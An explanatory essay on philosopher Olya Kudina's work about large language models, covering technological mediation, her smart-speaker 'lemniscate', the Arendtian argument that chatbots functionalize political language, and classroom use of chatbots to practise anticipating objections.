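# Olya Kudina on ChatGPT, large language models and the functionalization of language

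## What ideas about technology and meaning did Kudina bring to ChatGPT?

Olya Kudina is a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. She studies how technologies affect people's moral ideas, and since 2024 she has published three papers on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. In *Large language models, politics, and the functionalization of language*, Kudina and de Boer (2024) argue that LLMs threaten people's capacity for politics, and that misinformation is only part of the reason. In *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*, Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025) recommend chatbots to students who want to practise anticipating objections. A 2026 paper is about chatbots as aids to self-understanding. The later papers are more hopeful than the political one, but this doesn't necessarily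 mean that Kudina changed her mind, because the journal received the paper on reasoning in November 2023, more than nine months before the political paper appeared.

Kudina joined De Jonge Akademie, the Dutch academy for younger scholars, in March 2024, and it lists her as an assistant professor. She earned her doctorate at the University of Twente in 2019 under Peter-Paul Verbeek. Bas de Boer, her co-author on the political paper, is a philosopher of technology at Twente who has written a book on the instruments of neuroscience. He and Kudina belong to postphenomenology, a school that studies how particular technologies play a part in people's dealings with the world, and both had developed their views by studying other devices before ChatGPT existed.

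An LLM is a very large set of numbers together with a procedure for using them to continue a text. In training, computers process an enormous amount of writing, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the numbers so that the program gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Companies then train the model further, on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to requests. To answer a question, the program calculates a probability for every available token, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to understanding. Krämer (2025) describes one end of the dispute as the view that chatbots only calculate plausible sequences of words and are blind to meaning. More important here, this process means that the same question can produce different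 answers, unlike on a calculator, and that a confident tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is true. Ballsun-Stanton tells students to think of ChatGPT as a drunk tutor, "always authoritative and usually correct". The comparison is a little unfair because current chatbots sometimes express doubt, but the warning about tone still holds.

### Technological mediation

Postphenomenologists use the word "mediation" to describe how technology affects people. A technology makes some perceptions and actions easier and others harder, and people, in a particular culture, interpret what it offers and act on it. Postphenomenologists reject the view that a device is a neutral instrument that does what its user wants, with any good or harm coming from the user. They also reject technological determinism, the view that a device fixes how people will behave and society adjusts to it.

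In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, Kudina (2023) uses glass office doors as an example. Nobody installs them to change anyone's morals, but people who work behind glass come to expect openness from one another, have less privacy, and begin to watch themselves as a passer-by might. The doors are therefore not neutral tools, but they don't determine how people respond either, since the staff of one office may tape paper over the glass while the staff of another come to like the light.

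The American philosopher Don Ihde, who founded the approach, sorted the relations between people, technologies and the world into four kinds. People look through their glasses and forget them (embodiment). They read about the world on a screen (a hermeneutic, or interpretive, relation). They deal with a cash machine as a counterpart (alterity), and they don't notice Wi-Fi until it fails (background). A chatbot fits at least two of these, because the user converses with it and also learns about the world through it. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024), who applied Ihde's framework to ChatGPT, argue that it goes beyond the classical picture of mediation altogether.

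The thesis of mediation is hard to refute in general terms, because nearly everything people make affects what they notice and do. Its value depends on whether it helps people learn something specific about a particular device. Before ChatGPT, Kudina's most detailed attempt to use it this way was about the smart speaker.

### The hermeneutic lemniscate

Hans-Georg Gadamer, the German philosopher of interpretation, described understanding as a circle. Readers always bring expectations to a text, which Gadamer called prejudices in the old sense of pre-judgements. They test these expectations against the text, correct them, and bring the corrected versions to whatever they read next. Kudina (2021), in *Alexa, who am I?*, accepts this account but finds that it leaves out the technology that can stand between an interpreter and the world. When someone listens to a song, for example, the account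 includes the listener and the artist but not the loudspeaker.

Ihde's scheme can account for the loudspeaker, but Kudina thinks it runs in only one direction. It explains how a technology frames the world for a person, but not how the framed world then changes the person and, with them, their next interpretation. Verbeek had added that people and technologies constitute each other, but did not show how. Kudina therefore joins Gadamer's circle to Ihde's scheme and draws the result as a lemniscate, or infinity symbol, with the person at one end, the social and cultural world at the other, and the technology at the crossing. Her example is a person who asks a smart speaker for the local news.

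1. The person wakes the device with its special word, chooses a station and gives a clear command.
2. The device combines the request with its default settings, such as its location, and with the databases and options it has.
3. A news item comes back through the device, with whatever selection and slant the newsroom gave it.
4. The person hears the item in a certain voice (female by default on many devices), from an assistant with a chatty or a formal manner, over a connection that may be good or bad.

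The person's interpretation of the news and of the speaker becomes part of the expectations behind their next request, and the process repeats. Kudina insists that none of the three is the centre, including the one at the crossing point. A researcher could equally start from the device's design or from the culture, for instance by asking why households in Asia might take up such speakers faster than households in Europe.

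Kudina uses the term "appropriation" for the process by which people make a technology their own. Part of this process is practical and happens through use. Another part, which she calls projective, can begin long before anyone owns the technology, through advertisements, news reports and other people's worries. She imagines parents who put a speaker in a child's bedroom to tell bedtime stories, then remove it after hearing about privacy problems on the news or noticing an occasional glitch. The speaker is the same, but the parents now see it as a risk instead of a storyteller, and they may change their minds again.

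In *Olya Kudina*, a profile from TU Delft OPEN Publishing, Kudina traces her interest in voice assistants to the way they were changing how family members spoke to one another. To get a song, someone has to name it, perhaps with the artist and album, pronounce the words distinctly, and make sure that nobody else is talking. The assistants Kudina described handled speech as a series of commands or requests and treated courtesies, jokes and sarcasm as noise, so people learned to be brief.

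The effect on people's view of themselves is clearest among those who speak English as a second language. Kudina cites a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues, in which such users blamed the assistant's errors on their own poor English and began to plan and adjust what they said to it. Ihde's scheme leaves out this path from the technology back to the user, and the study is the paper's best support for drawing the figure as a loop.

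The support is patchier elsewhere. Kudina did no fieldwork in homes for this study and relied on other people's, which had mixed results. Burton and Gaskin found in 2019 that adults grew frustrated with their assistants, but that ordering a device around did not make them ruder to other people. They suspected that children might be more susceptible because their habits are less settled. A 2020 study by Ureta and colleagues reported that children's speech and thinking suffered from the short time the devices allowed for an answer, the interruptions and the misheard words. Wiederhold had argued in 2018 that children who use assistants learn to expect an immediate answer to everything. The lemniscate is compatible with all these results and would have been equally compatible with the opposite ones. It doesn't predict whether a habit of speech will carry over from machines to people, so it is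 more useful as a guide to where to look.

Kudina does not think the outcome is fixed, because people also push back. Some owners fitted their speakers with a cap, from a design called Project Alias, that feeds white noise into the microphone until the owner says a word they have chosen. Others unplug the speaker for part of the day. Debates about privacy usually present a choice between accepting the risk and doing without the device, but these owners found an option in between. In a companion paper, *Alexa, Define Empowerment*, Kudina and Coeckelbergh treat this kind of informed and critical use as a way for people to regain some power over the assistants in their homes.

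### How a value can change its meaning

Some exchanges between a household and its smart speaker are moral from the start. Many voice assistants had women's voices and playfully deflected sexual insults, and a 2019 UNESCO report by West and colleagues warned that this would spread an image of women as servile. In her book, Kudina makes the more general argument that technologies take part in "moral hermeneutics", her term for how people arrive at their moral intuitions and choices and later revise them.

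In a study of ultrasound, Verbeek argued that the picture of a fetus on a screen affects how expectant parents deliberate about its future and what they feel responsible for. In his account, the parents' decisions change while their values stay the same. In her doctoral thesis, *The technological mediation of morality*, Kudina (2019) went further, arguing that technologies help shape what values mean, including the values people use to judge those technologies. She called this value dynamism. The idea draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey, who held that values grow out of practices as well as guiding them. If he is right, a new practice may change a value.

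Kudina first works through the case of privacy and Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera that Google put on limited release in 2013. Some places declared themselves Glass-free zones, and people began to draw up an etiquette for wearers. Kudina reads these reactions as signs that the connection and openness Glass promoted clashed with a privacy that people were not ready to give up. She then studied YouTube comments about Glass and found that people raised several different dimensions of privacy in connection with what the glasses made possible. Someone who thinks of privacy as control over letters, files and the front door has little reason to ask whether it also covers a chat in a café until the friend across the table is wearing a camera.

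Kudina presents the study as preliminary, and she defines value dynamism broadly. It includes cases where a technology reveals an existing idea of a value or shifts the emphasis among several, as well as cases where a new meaning appears. Comments on a video are good evidence for the first two. To show that privacy had taken on a new meaning, one would want to know what the same people thought before they had heard of Glass. The comments do at least show people working out what they care about. Many of the commenters had probably never worn the glasses, which fits Kudina's point that appropriation begins before use.

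In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows what its effects will be, and by the time the effects are plain, society depends on it too heavily to change it easily. Value dynamism makes the dilemma worse because the standards people use to judge a technology may change along with it. People who have lived with a device for ten years may approve of it by a standard that the device helped to form. Kudina answers that technologies mediate values without defining them, so people remain responsible for what their values become. This seems right, but it does not say which version of a value people should follow when the old and the new conflict. Anyone who claims that a technology has damaged some human capacity, as Kudina and de Boer do about LLMs, must explain why the older standard should still count.

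At the start of the book, Kudina names technologies including Google Glass, a chip for choosing a child's sex, Covid tracking apps and AI voice assistants like Alexa. Little of what researchers learned about those assistants applies directly to ChatGPT. The smart speakers of 2021 worked best with clipped commands. A chatbot accepts a long, hesitant, misspelt or sarcastic message and returns several paragraphs of good prose, so if it changes how people talk, it must do so in some other way. Kudina also left open whether the lemniscate, which she had tried out on individuals and families, could be useful in social and political life.

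The theory of mediation still applies to chatbots as a way of asking about them that does not begin with their mistakes. Kudina and de Boer point out that most of the public argument about chatbots and democracy concerns false information. On the theory of mediation, that cannot be the whole problem, though it may look that way to someone who thinks of a chatbot as a neutral source of answers. Even if a chatbot gave only correct answers, its users would have to put their questions in some form, would get back finished sentences that no one had to vouch for, and would take the habit into conversations with other people. One could still ask what that would do to the way they speak and judge.

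## What is the functionalization of language, and why would it harm politics?

Political campaigns already use LLMs, which is one reason for the worry about misinformation. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, notes that campaigns have used them to answer voters' questions and send personal messages, and that they can also draft speeches and simulate debates. Kudina and de Boer describe the worry as being about people's ability to evaluate what they read, which people need in order to deliberate and make informed decisions. They think LLMs also matter politically for "political subjectivity", which means being, and understanding oneself as, someone who can speak, judge and act in public affairs.

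A citizen can have excellent information and still be unable or unwilling to do anything with it in public. Worrying only about misinformation overlooks this problem, because it assumes that citizens are ready to judge and act. Becker (2026), in *Truth, text, and technology*, also finds the focus on misinformation too narrow, and sees a deeper threat to the relationship that citizens and institutions maintain through texts.

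Kudina and de Boer draw on Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault. With the links filled in from those two thinkers, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People become political subjects by speaking and acting among others.
2. Speech can do this because it shows who the speaker is and can start something new. Language that serves only to get a result cannot.
3. LLMs encourage people to use language only to get a result.
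4. People who do so lose practice in critical engagement and collective action.
5. LLMs therefore threaten political subjectivity, whether or not what they write is true.

Kudina and de Boer state that LLMs contribute to "political de-skilling" by influencing the capacities for critical engagement and collective action, and that this threatens political subjectivity. The explanation that this happens through lack of practice is an inference, though it is hard to see how else people would lose a skill.

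### Arendt on speech

Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), separates action from labour, which keeps people alive, and from work, which produces lasting objects. Action is what people do directly with one another, mostly by speaking. To act is to begin something, and nobody can predict where it will lead. Through speech, others learn who is acting. Without speech, Arendt writes, "performing robots" would do the deeds, and nobody would understand what was done. She compares entering the human world by word and deed to a second birth. People don't do this out of necessity, as they labour, or because it is useful.

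Her central contrast is between who somebody is and what they are. What a person is includes their talents, qualities and shortcomings, which they can display or hide. Who a person is shows in everything they say and do, usually without their being able to control it or even see it. Anyone who tries to describe who a person is ends up listing qualities that other people share.

In *Disclosing the person in renal care coordination*, Gunnarson (2022) applies this contrast to Swedish kidney clinics. He observed 21 conversations between patients and specialist nurses, whose job includes explaining treatments and encouraging patients to choose a form of dialysis they can manage themselves. The nurses kept trying to find out who the patient was, beyond the diagnosis and the role of patient. This required an exchange that neither side could plan, and Gunnarson doubts that a standardized model of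 care can provide it.

Kudina and de Boer speak of Arendt's distinction between speech and language, but in the opening pages of her chapter on action, Arendt draws the line within speech. Speech can reveal the speaker or merely convey information, and she thinks a system of signs, as in mathematics, might be more useful for the second purpose. Where people are only for or against one another, as in war, speech becomes "mere talk", one more means to an end, whether it deceives the enemy or dazzles everybody with propaganda. This is the nearest thing in her book to the functionalization of language, which one can define as treating language as a tool for getting a result, at the expense of its role in how people appear to one another and act together. An essay from the Theopolis Institute takes a similar distinction from Eugen Rosenstock-Huessy, who saw language as what speech leaves behind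 once the speakers have gone, a view on which an LLM's training data is an enormous store of what past speech has left behind.

### Marcuse's use of the phrase

Sixty years before the paper, Marcuse (1964) used "functionalization of language" in *One-Dimensional Man* to describe a way of talking that identifies things with their function and leaves no room to ask whether they could be otherwise. His examples from Cold War America include the "clean bomb", an advertisement for a luxury fallout shelter, and the abbreviation NATO, which keeps people from asking why Greece and Turkey belong to a North Atlantic treaty. He did not object to plain words for everyday objects, but he thought that with political words the result was "an abridgement of meaning which has a political connotation".

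In summarizing their argument, Kudina and de Boer name Arendt and Foucault, not Marcuse, as the thinkers they draw on, so the shared phrase alone doesn't show that they took the idea from him. The ideas also differ, since Marcuse complains that certain words have lost part of their meaning, whoever says them, while an Arendtian complaint is about who says the words and to whom. A chatbot's prose seldom resembles Marcuse's examples, because it runs to several paragraphs and the chatbot will give four definitions of freedom on request. But he might have recognized the way it addresses people. He noticed that advertisers and politicians spoke of "your" congressman and "your" favourite drugstore, which made standard goods seem to be there "especially for you".

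### How a chatbot functionalizes language

Language is functionalized partly through training. Companies tune a model on ratings of its answers, so a text counts as good if it gets a result. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti draws on Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to argue that a chatbot adapts to what its users write but does not reflect on its own norms and reorient itself by them, as a partner in communication must.

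For philosophers of mediation, how people use a chatbot should matter more than how it is built. When someone states a purpose and receives a finished text, writing becomes like ordering a product. Functionalization in this sense is a relation between user and program, and it comes in degrees. People also chat with bots for company, without seeking a result, and a poet may spend an afternoon arguing with one about a single line.

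Improbable words are different from improbable deeds. So although Arendt writes that the new always happens against the odds of "statistical laws", and an LLM works by calculating which words are probable, it doesn't follow that nothing an LLM writes could begin anything. A commonplace sentence such as "I'm not leaving" can start a revolt, and a chatbot with its randomness turned up will produce astonishing sentences that commit nobody to anything. Ohly (2024), in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, uses Arendt to discuss the fear that people will cede political action to machines. That fear doesn't depend on how original the machines' prose is.

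### An illustration: two letters about a bus

Suppose a council plans to close a bus line. A resident who takes the bus every Sunday to see her sister in a care home wants to object.

In one version of the story, she spends the whole evening writing the letter herself. It rambles, gets the date of the consultation wrong and accuses the councillors of never having stood at the cemetery stop in February. While writing, she notices that she minds less about her own journey than about her sister, who may think she has stopped coming. She ends by saying that she will be at Thursday's meeting and has two spare seats in a neighbour's car.

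In the other version, she asks a chatbot for a letter, mentioning her age and the care home. A minute later she has a polite, accurate page about access for older people, traffic and the council's duty to consult. She signs and sends it, and the council keeps the bus.

Judged only as an instrument, the chatbot's letter is plainly better, but on the Arendtian view something is missing. The councillors have learned what the resident is, an older passenger with a relative in care, but very little about who she is. She hasn't found out what she cares about. She has risked little, because anyone who calls the letter foolish is not quite calling her foolish. And she has started nothing among her neighbours, because she used the letter only to request a decision from the council. Saving the bus doesn't make up for this, because Arendt didn't judge action by its success. Arendt says action almost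 never achieves its purpose, because it takes place among too many people with conflicting wills.

The Hedgehog Review (2024) reports the case of a man in Michigan who gave ChatGPT some facts about his daughter and got back a pretty good toast for her wedding, possibly better than he would have managed. He then wrote his own. This makes sense because the guests wanted to hear from the bride's father, not to get information about her. But a council does need information, and the resident needs her bus. The argument that LLMs would harm politics therefore works only if politics, like the wedding, is at least partly about hearing from particular people.

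Arendt thinks it is, but she supplies an objection in explaining why. She says that most speech is about practical matters between people, yet still reveals the speaker. Only complete silence and perfect passivity would hide who someone is. For her, the basic error of materialism in politics is to overlook that people inevitably disclose themselves, even when they are intent on some material object. The kidney nurses' conversations, for example, had a medical purpose and still let a person appear. So usefulness alone cannot ruin speech. The resident with the chatbot has also shown something of herself by deciding to object and signing her name. If she would otherwise have written nothing, the chatbot has brought her closer to politics. The damage must come from letting the program's words replace hers when she could have found her own.

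### De-skilling

De-skilling happens through habit, so people won't lose their political capacities by having ChatGPT write one letter. The term comes from the study of work. In 1974 Harry Braverman argued that managers had divided up skilled trades so that workers no longer needed a craftsman's knowledge, and eventually lost it.

For the individual, the claim would be that a resident who always sends the chatbot's letters gets little practice in working out what she thinks or answering someone who disagrees. The collective loss is harder to spot because it could occur even if every letter were good. Neighbours who each have a persuasive letter have less reason to meet. If they don't meet, they don't discover that the school run and the care home need different timetables, and nobody learns to chair a meeting at which people shout. Jacobin's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys*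 (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of political movements. It grants that delegating to AI saves time but warns of a "cognitive debt".

Institutions can reinforce the habit. If the council has a program sort the letters by theme, it files the resident's letter under "access for older people", which again describes what she is. *Computing Consensus* (Connor, 2026) finds a comparable idea among developers. It analyses their public discussions and press coverage of Polis, an online tool for gathering opinions from large groups. Connor argues that the developers redefine consensus as a pattern that computation makes visible, rather than something people reach by talking. Consensus in this sense doesn't require people to persuade one another. The redefinition, Connor argues, makes deliberative democracy look like a computing problem well suited to LLMs.

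The idea of de-skilling doesn't fit easily with Arendt's philosophy, however. Skills are among the gifts and talents that make up what somebody is, whereas Arendt describes speech and action as an initiative that no human being can refrain from and still be human. People don't forget how to begin something the way they forget long division. Kudina and de Boer could reply that beginning needs support, because someone has to be able to put an objection into words and other people have to be there to hear it, and both can decay. This seems to me a sound defence of the word "de-skilling", but it makes the argument depend more on a claim about what people will do than on Arendt's philosophy.

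### Counter-conduct and frank speech

Foucault liked that "conduct" can mean both leading people and the way people behave. In lectures in 1978, he used "counter-conduct" for the struggle against being led in a particular way. His examples included medieval Christians who escaped the direction of priests, while remaining Christian, through mysticism, ascetic discipline or communities of their own. Gig workers who learned to game Uber's surge pricing without ever seeing the algorithm might be a present-day example. Longo and Kudina (2026) mention these workers in passing in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*.

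Kudina and de Boer use counter-conduct to explain in what sense LLMs lead to de-skilling, which suggests that the skills at risk include the ability to refuse. A chatbot gently steers its users by making one way of writing much easier than the others. A resident who requests a letter to the council will usually get one in the council's own register, about passenger numbers, costs and consultation. It is unlikely to include the question of why a bus has to pay for itself, or a proposal that the neighbours run a minibus. She can request an insolent letter and will probably get one, but she has to think of it first. Marcuse found this kind of resistance in the slang of his day, such as "boob tube", which ordinary people used to mock official language.

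Foucault also offers a way to call LLMs a threat without saying that they determine how people behave, because in his account power works on people who could act differently. Longo and Kudina recount that Verbeek had already used Foucault to treat power as a feature of mediation itself. Kudina and de Boer end their paper by asking how to acknowledge the impact of LLMs on political agency without technological determinism. They point to parrhesia as a practice through which people can form their political subjectivity in relation to LLMs.

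Parrhesia, which Foucault lectured on in the last years of his life, is the Greek word for telling the truth frankly at personal risk. The speaker believes what she says, feels a duty to say it, and says it openly to someone who could punish her for it. A grammar teacher who tells pupils the truth isn't practising parrhesia, because she risks nothing by it. A tyrant can't practise it either, because he has nobody to fear. Foucault contrasted parrhesia with rhetoric, which teaches people to persuade whether or not they believe what they are saying. By these criteria a chatbot doesn't practise parrhesia, however blunt and accurate it is, because answering doesn't put it at risk.

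It is less clear what parrhesia "in relation to LLMs" would look like. A resident might practice it by taking the chatbot's figures to Thursday's meeting, saying in her own words why the bus matters to her, and staying for questions. Telling a chatbot that it is wrong is a weaker example because it takes no courage. The resident has used an LLM and spoken frankly, so the argument does not require anyone to give up the technology.

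The remedy depends on the capacity that is supposed to be in decline, since people who have lost the habit of speaking for themselves are unlikely to speak at personal risk. Kudina and de Boer can avoid this circularity if de-skilling is gradual and reversible, so that people still have enough of the skill to practise it, but that makes the threat less serious. Frankness also needs a listener. Foucault described a kind of pact in which the powerful agree to hear the truth without punishing the person who tells it, and the resident's courage cannot make a councillor read the letters.

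### Accurate machines, form letters and speechwriters

A more accurate model would ease the worry about misinformation but not the worry about functionalization. The resident's chatbot letter was already correct, and accuracy cannot settle whether the council should spend its money on the bus or the library. Greater accuracy might even speed up de-skilling, because mistakes give people a reason to read what they sign. Facts still matter to the kind of politics Arendt wanted. In her 1967 essay "Truth and Politics", she called freedom of opinion a farce unless people have reliable factual information. The two worries are therefore compatible.

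A harder objection is that people borrowed words long before LLMs existed. Charities print postcards for their supporters to sign, and politicians read speeches that their staff wrote. In ancient Athens, whose public life Arendt admired, litigants had to speak for themselves in court, but many bought their speeches from professionals such as Lysias. According to an ancient story, Lysias offered one to Socrates, who said it was a fine speech but didn't suit him.

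These cases suggest that who wrote the words matters less than whether someone takes responsibility for them. A politician with a speechwriter still faces the audience, takes questions and has to answer for the speech afterwards. A reader learns almost nothing about the person who signs a printed postcard, but everyone can see that the card belongs to a campaign, and joining a campaign is a modest way of acting together. The chatbot's letter looks like one person's own work. A councillor who receives a thousand of them cannot tell whether a thousand people have thought about the bus, and the senders may not know about each other.

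The other difference is scale. Few people ever had a speechwriter, and hardly anyone had one for messages to the neighbours. Since Kudina and de Boer say that LLMs "contribute to" de-skilling, they can accept that functionalization is old and hold that LLMs spread it further. But the claim that it will spread is a prediction, and Arendt's distinction can establish only that a correct and successful letter may lack something politically valuable, not that people will send such letters in place of their own or that those who do will become worse at arguing and organizing. To test these predictions, researchers would have to follow chatbot users over time, including those who would otherwise have stayed silent about the bus, and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

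## Can chatbots also help people to reason and to understand themselves?

Kudina was looking for good uses of chatbots well before she and de Boer published their warning. On 6 April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, she gave a seminar in Delft on the "critical appropriation" of LLMs. In the announcement, TU Delft's *Preliminary moral reflections on Large Language Models* (2023), she mentions the fear that students who stop writing will lose a chance to reason critically. She also lists the companies' power, the environmental impact and privacy as problems, but her aim was "human-AI collaboration".

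Early that year she had told Delta, the university's newspaper, that people overestimated ChatGPT. She said it sometimes gave the same argument three times in different words instead of three arguments. She still thought teachers should explore it, since students would find a way to use it anyway. In May 2024 she lectured on the same theme in Antwerp. In the abstract, University of Antwerp's *Large Language Models and the value of education*, she said she would draw on her own use of ChatGPT in philosophy classes. The political paper appeared that September, so she was expressing both hopes and worries during the same period.

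### Practising objections

Kudina and colleagues define proleptic reasoning as anticipating objections to an argument, stating them charitably and answering them. People often do this together, when one makes a claim and another challenges it. It is harder alone, because people tend to notice and remember what supports the view they already hold. Darwin made it a rule to write down at once any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than welcome ones.

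The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that groups can reason better than individuals, because people who disagree are biased in different directions and each side catches what the other misses. Kudina and colleagues propose that a chatbot can argue the other side. They call this a "scaffold", a term from developmental psychology for outside support that helps a learner do something difficult.

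Kudina and colleagues give two old reasons for wanting the skill. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that true opinions run away unless we tie them down by working out why they are true. A student who has already met the main objections can keep a true belief when someone challenges it, or give up a false one. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill (Kudina and colleagues credit both) argue that an opinion nobody contests becomes a "dead dogma", and that people should be able to answer at least the common objections to their beliefs. LLMs should be good at producing these objections because they learn which words usually follow which. This also makes them repeat stereotypes, but students need to know a stereotype to argue with people who believe it.

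Kudina has used chatbots this way in classes at Delft and Yale. She assigned readings, then had students use a chatbot to prepare for a debate on whether governments should use AI to help decide who receives social benefits. This is a sensitive subject in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. The sample prompt was a request for two arguments and three counterarguments in at most 250 words, with academic references. Students rewrote the prompt, checked the sources and worked out how their classmates might object. They often found that the chatbot had invented the references. Kudina also noticed that students whose first language was not English could put their thoughts into words faster with a chatbot.

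Kudina and colleagues also tried the method on their own essay about virtue, luck and temptation. They told the chatbot to act as devil's advocate, define proleptic reasoning and draw up a checklist before turning to the essay. OpenAI's o1 suggested that the essay address the possibility that someone who is never tempted might be saintly, or might just lack outside pressure. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified an assumption that people need temptation to develop certain virtues, and added that repeatedly resisting temptation might wear down willpower. Kudina and colleagues needed three attempts and some edits to the prompt to get these responses.

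Kudina and colleagues present the remark about willpower as part of Claude's best response, but when Martin Hagger and colleagues tested the effect in 23 laboratories in 2016, they found almost no sign of it. This makes the remark a better exercise than it looks. A student who checked it would learn something about both willpower and chatbots, and would avoid putting a doubtful claim into an essay.

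### Why a chatbot's mistakes might be useful

Kudina and colleagues discuss three popular comparisons for chatbots, each of which puts the responsibility on the student. Someone who uses a calculator should have learned arithmetic first. A driver needs a licence and has to watch the road even in a car that can park itself. Ballsun-Stanton's drunk tutor always sounds sure, so the student has to check everything. Kudina and colleagues conclude that unreliability can be an advantage when students assess a chatbot's objections, because they learn by establishing that an objection is good or by finding out why it is bad.

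Strictly, this is an argument for checking. Mistakes help students only by giving them a reason to check, and they don't help anyone who misses them. Kudina and colleagues therefore say that LLMs are most valuable to learners who have already put in a lot of work, and that teachers should not introduce ChatGPT before students can understand a literature and write critically about it. But they also recommend the objection about temptation because a beginner might never have met it. Although beginners have the most to gain from a new objection, they are also the least able to tell whether it is any good.

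The order they recommend may also be hard to follow. In a survey of Delft students reported by Delta, 85% of respondents at Kudina's faculty admitted to some form of dependency on AI. Delta also reports that many students already rely on it for homework at secondary school.

The evidence that the method works comes from teachers' observations of their own classes, without a comparison group. Kudina and colleagues call their examples "non-conclusive" and want a formal evaluation. Several examples come from Ballsun-Stanton's course on AI techniques at Macquarie University in Australia, where students learned to test and improve their writing with a chatbot but the teachers had no time to cover proleptic prompting. One exhausted student there asked Claude to mark an essay harshly and begged it to be honest. This is a sensible use of a chatbot, but it isn't quite the skill in question, because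 the student was asking for faults and not yet trying to foresee them.

A colleague's critical thinking class went worse. Many of the low-effort essays had exactly the same structure and flaws, because students had given the free version of ChatGPT much the same prompt and received nearly identical answers. Kudina and colleagues treat this as a lesson about careless use. It is also a problem for their appeal to Mercier and Sperber. A group corrects its members' biases only if the members are biased in different ways, and if everyone gets their objections from one model, the whole class may overlook the same thing.

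### Better models and the drunk tutor

Kudina and colleagues doubted that LLMs could do original or inductive analysis, and said that LLMs sample common arguments from the internet. This is now out of date as a general claim about what models can do. In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, a system in which an LLM writes short programs, a second program scores them, and the LLM tries to improve on the best. FunSearch found a larger "cap set" (a set of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known, and new rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. The LLM could not have copied these results from the internet, because nobody had found them before. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics.

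Ballsun-Stanton had observed, more narrowly, that the models were good at deduction but lacked the judgement for induction, though he allowed that this might change with scale. Results in mathematics don't settle whether models have that judgement, because a computer can check a proof, whereas people have to decide for themselves whether an objection about social benefits is fair.

Someone who wants to test an argument is better off with an opponent who has new ideas, so the case for practising with chatbots never depended on their being unoriginal. But it did assume that the student could judge soberly what the chatbot said, and new ideas make that harder. FunSearch used a program to discard the LLM's bad ideas, whereas in a philosophy class the student has to do this. An undergraduate may be unable to tell a deep objection from a confused one that is stated confidently.

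The comparison to a drunk tutor now fits some models much better than others. Developers can train a model to say that it doesn't know, and models differ in how often they guess instead. Kudina and colleagues' claim that chatbots can never represent useful uncertainty is too strong for a model that declines to answer some of the questions it would have got wrong. It would help students to know how often their model guesses, because a wrong guess can sound as confident as a correct answer.

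Learning the subject first and checking the chatbot's answers is still good advice. There is less reason to hope that mistakes will keep students alert. In 2023 a class could catch a chatbot inventing references in a single afternoon, but if students check twenty references and find nothing wrong, few will keep checking.

### From the chatbot to the classroom

The most important claim for the political argument is that practice with a chatbot might carry over to people. Students often find it unkind to challenge one another. Ballsun-Stanton saw several of them try out arguments on an LLM first, using it as a "consequence-free zone" where they could not look bad in front of the class. In another exercise, students played members of the American cabinet debating policy in 1947. They fed the other side's arguments to Claude to work out their replies, and were more inclined to take criticism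 as aimed at the character they were playing than at themselves. Kudina and colleagues hope that students who practise arguing this way will argue more civilly with classmates and later with fellow citizens.

Kudina and de Boer recommend parrhesia, which requires the speaker to take a risk. A consequence-free zone can still be compatible with this if people use the chatbot to rehearse. The resident who wants to save her bus could ask it which objections the council is likely to raise, think about her answers, and still write her own letter and speak at Thursday's meeting. She would be using language as a tool with the chatbot and in Arendt's fuller sense with her neighbours. Kudina and colleagues encourage something like this division when they tell students that prompting is closer to programming than to conversation.

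It is unclear whether people will keep to the division. A student who has practised arguing with a chatbot may find it easier to face a classmate, or may come to prefer an opponent that never takes offence, but nobody in these classes measured which happened.

### Asking ChatGPT for a portrait

Longo and Kudina write about a more private use, in which people ask ChatGPT to describe them from their past conversations or to tell them something about themselves that they don't know. They chose this case because critics say that postphenomenology has a "political deficit". The philosopher David Kaplan warned in 2009 that it risked being naïve about power unless it took account of political economy and history. Andrew Feenberg, another critic, wants postphenomenologists to study how technologies form groups of people. On this view, a philosopher who looks at one person using one device will miss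 the company that sells the device and the society it affects.

Longo and Kudina answer that the person with the device was never alone. The model was trained on a great deal of other people's writing, including their prejudices. The user judges its answer by standards that other people taught her, and she may well show them the result. This is a good reply to the charge of individualism but a less complete reply to Kaplan, because someone can know all this about a conversation and still not know who profits from it or who chose the chatbot's tone. In her 2023 seminar, Kudina called power relations with the corporate sector a crucial point, but she and Longo give them little attention here.

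They also reject the common picture of an algorithm as a "black box" that someone must open before the public can judge it. They say this picture rests on the assumptions that an algorithm's politics is hidden in its code and that the algorithm acts on people from outside. They compare the mistake to one described by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Someone who read every line of a program and then asked where its politics was would be making a similar mistake.

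The comparison is a reason to think that disclosure is not enough, but disclosure still matters. If a hiring program marks down applicants from certain districts, an applicant could reflect on her rejection for years without discovering this, while an auditor might find it in a week. Longo and Kudina accept this in practice, since they want policymakers to examine how AI affects people's lives alongside audits of models and data.

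Their alternative comes from Arendt, who rejected Plato's view that the truth about politics lies behind appearances. In her lectures on Kant, published in 1982 after her death, she held that critics and spectators make up the public realm more than the people who act in it do. A spectator judges an event by imagining how it looks to others, and tries to reach a view they could understand even if they don't share it. Judging in this sense is already a way of dealing with other people, though the spectator may be alone.

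In discussing the bus letter, Kudina and de Boer rely on Arendt's account of speech, in which people show who they are by speaking and acting. Longo and Kudina give more weight to her account of judgment. This difference helps explain how Arendt can support both a warning and a more hopeful view. A woman who reads ChatGPT's description of her has not yet said anything in public, but she can look at herself as a spectator would and decide whether the description is fair.

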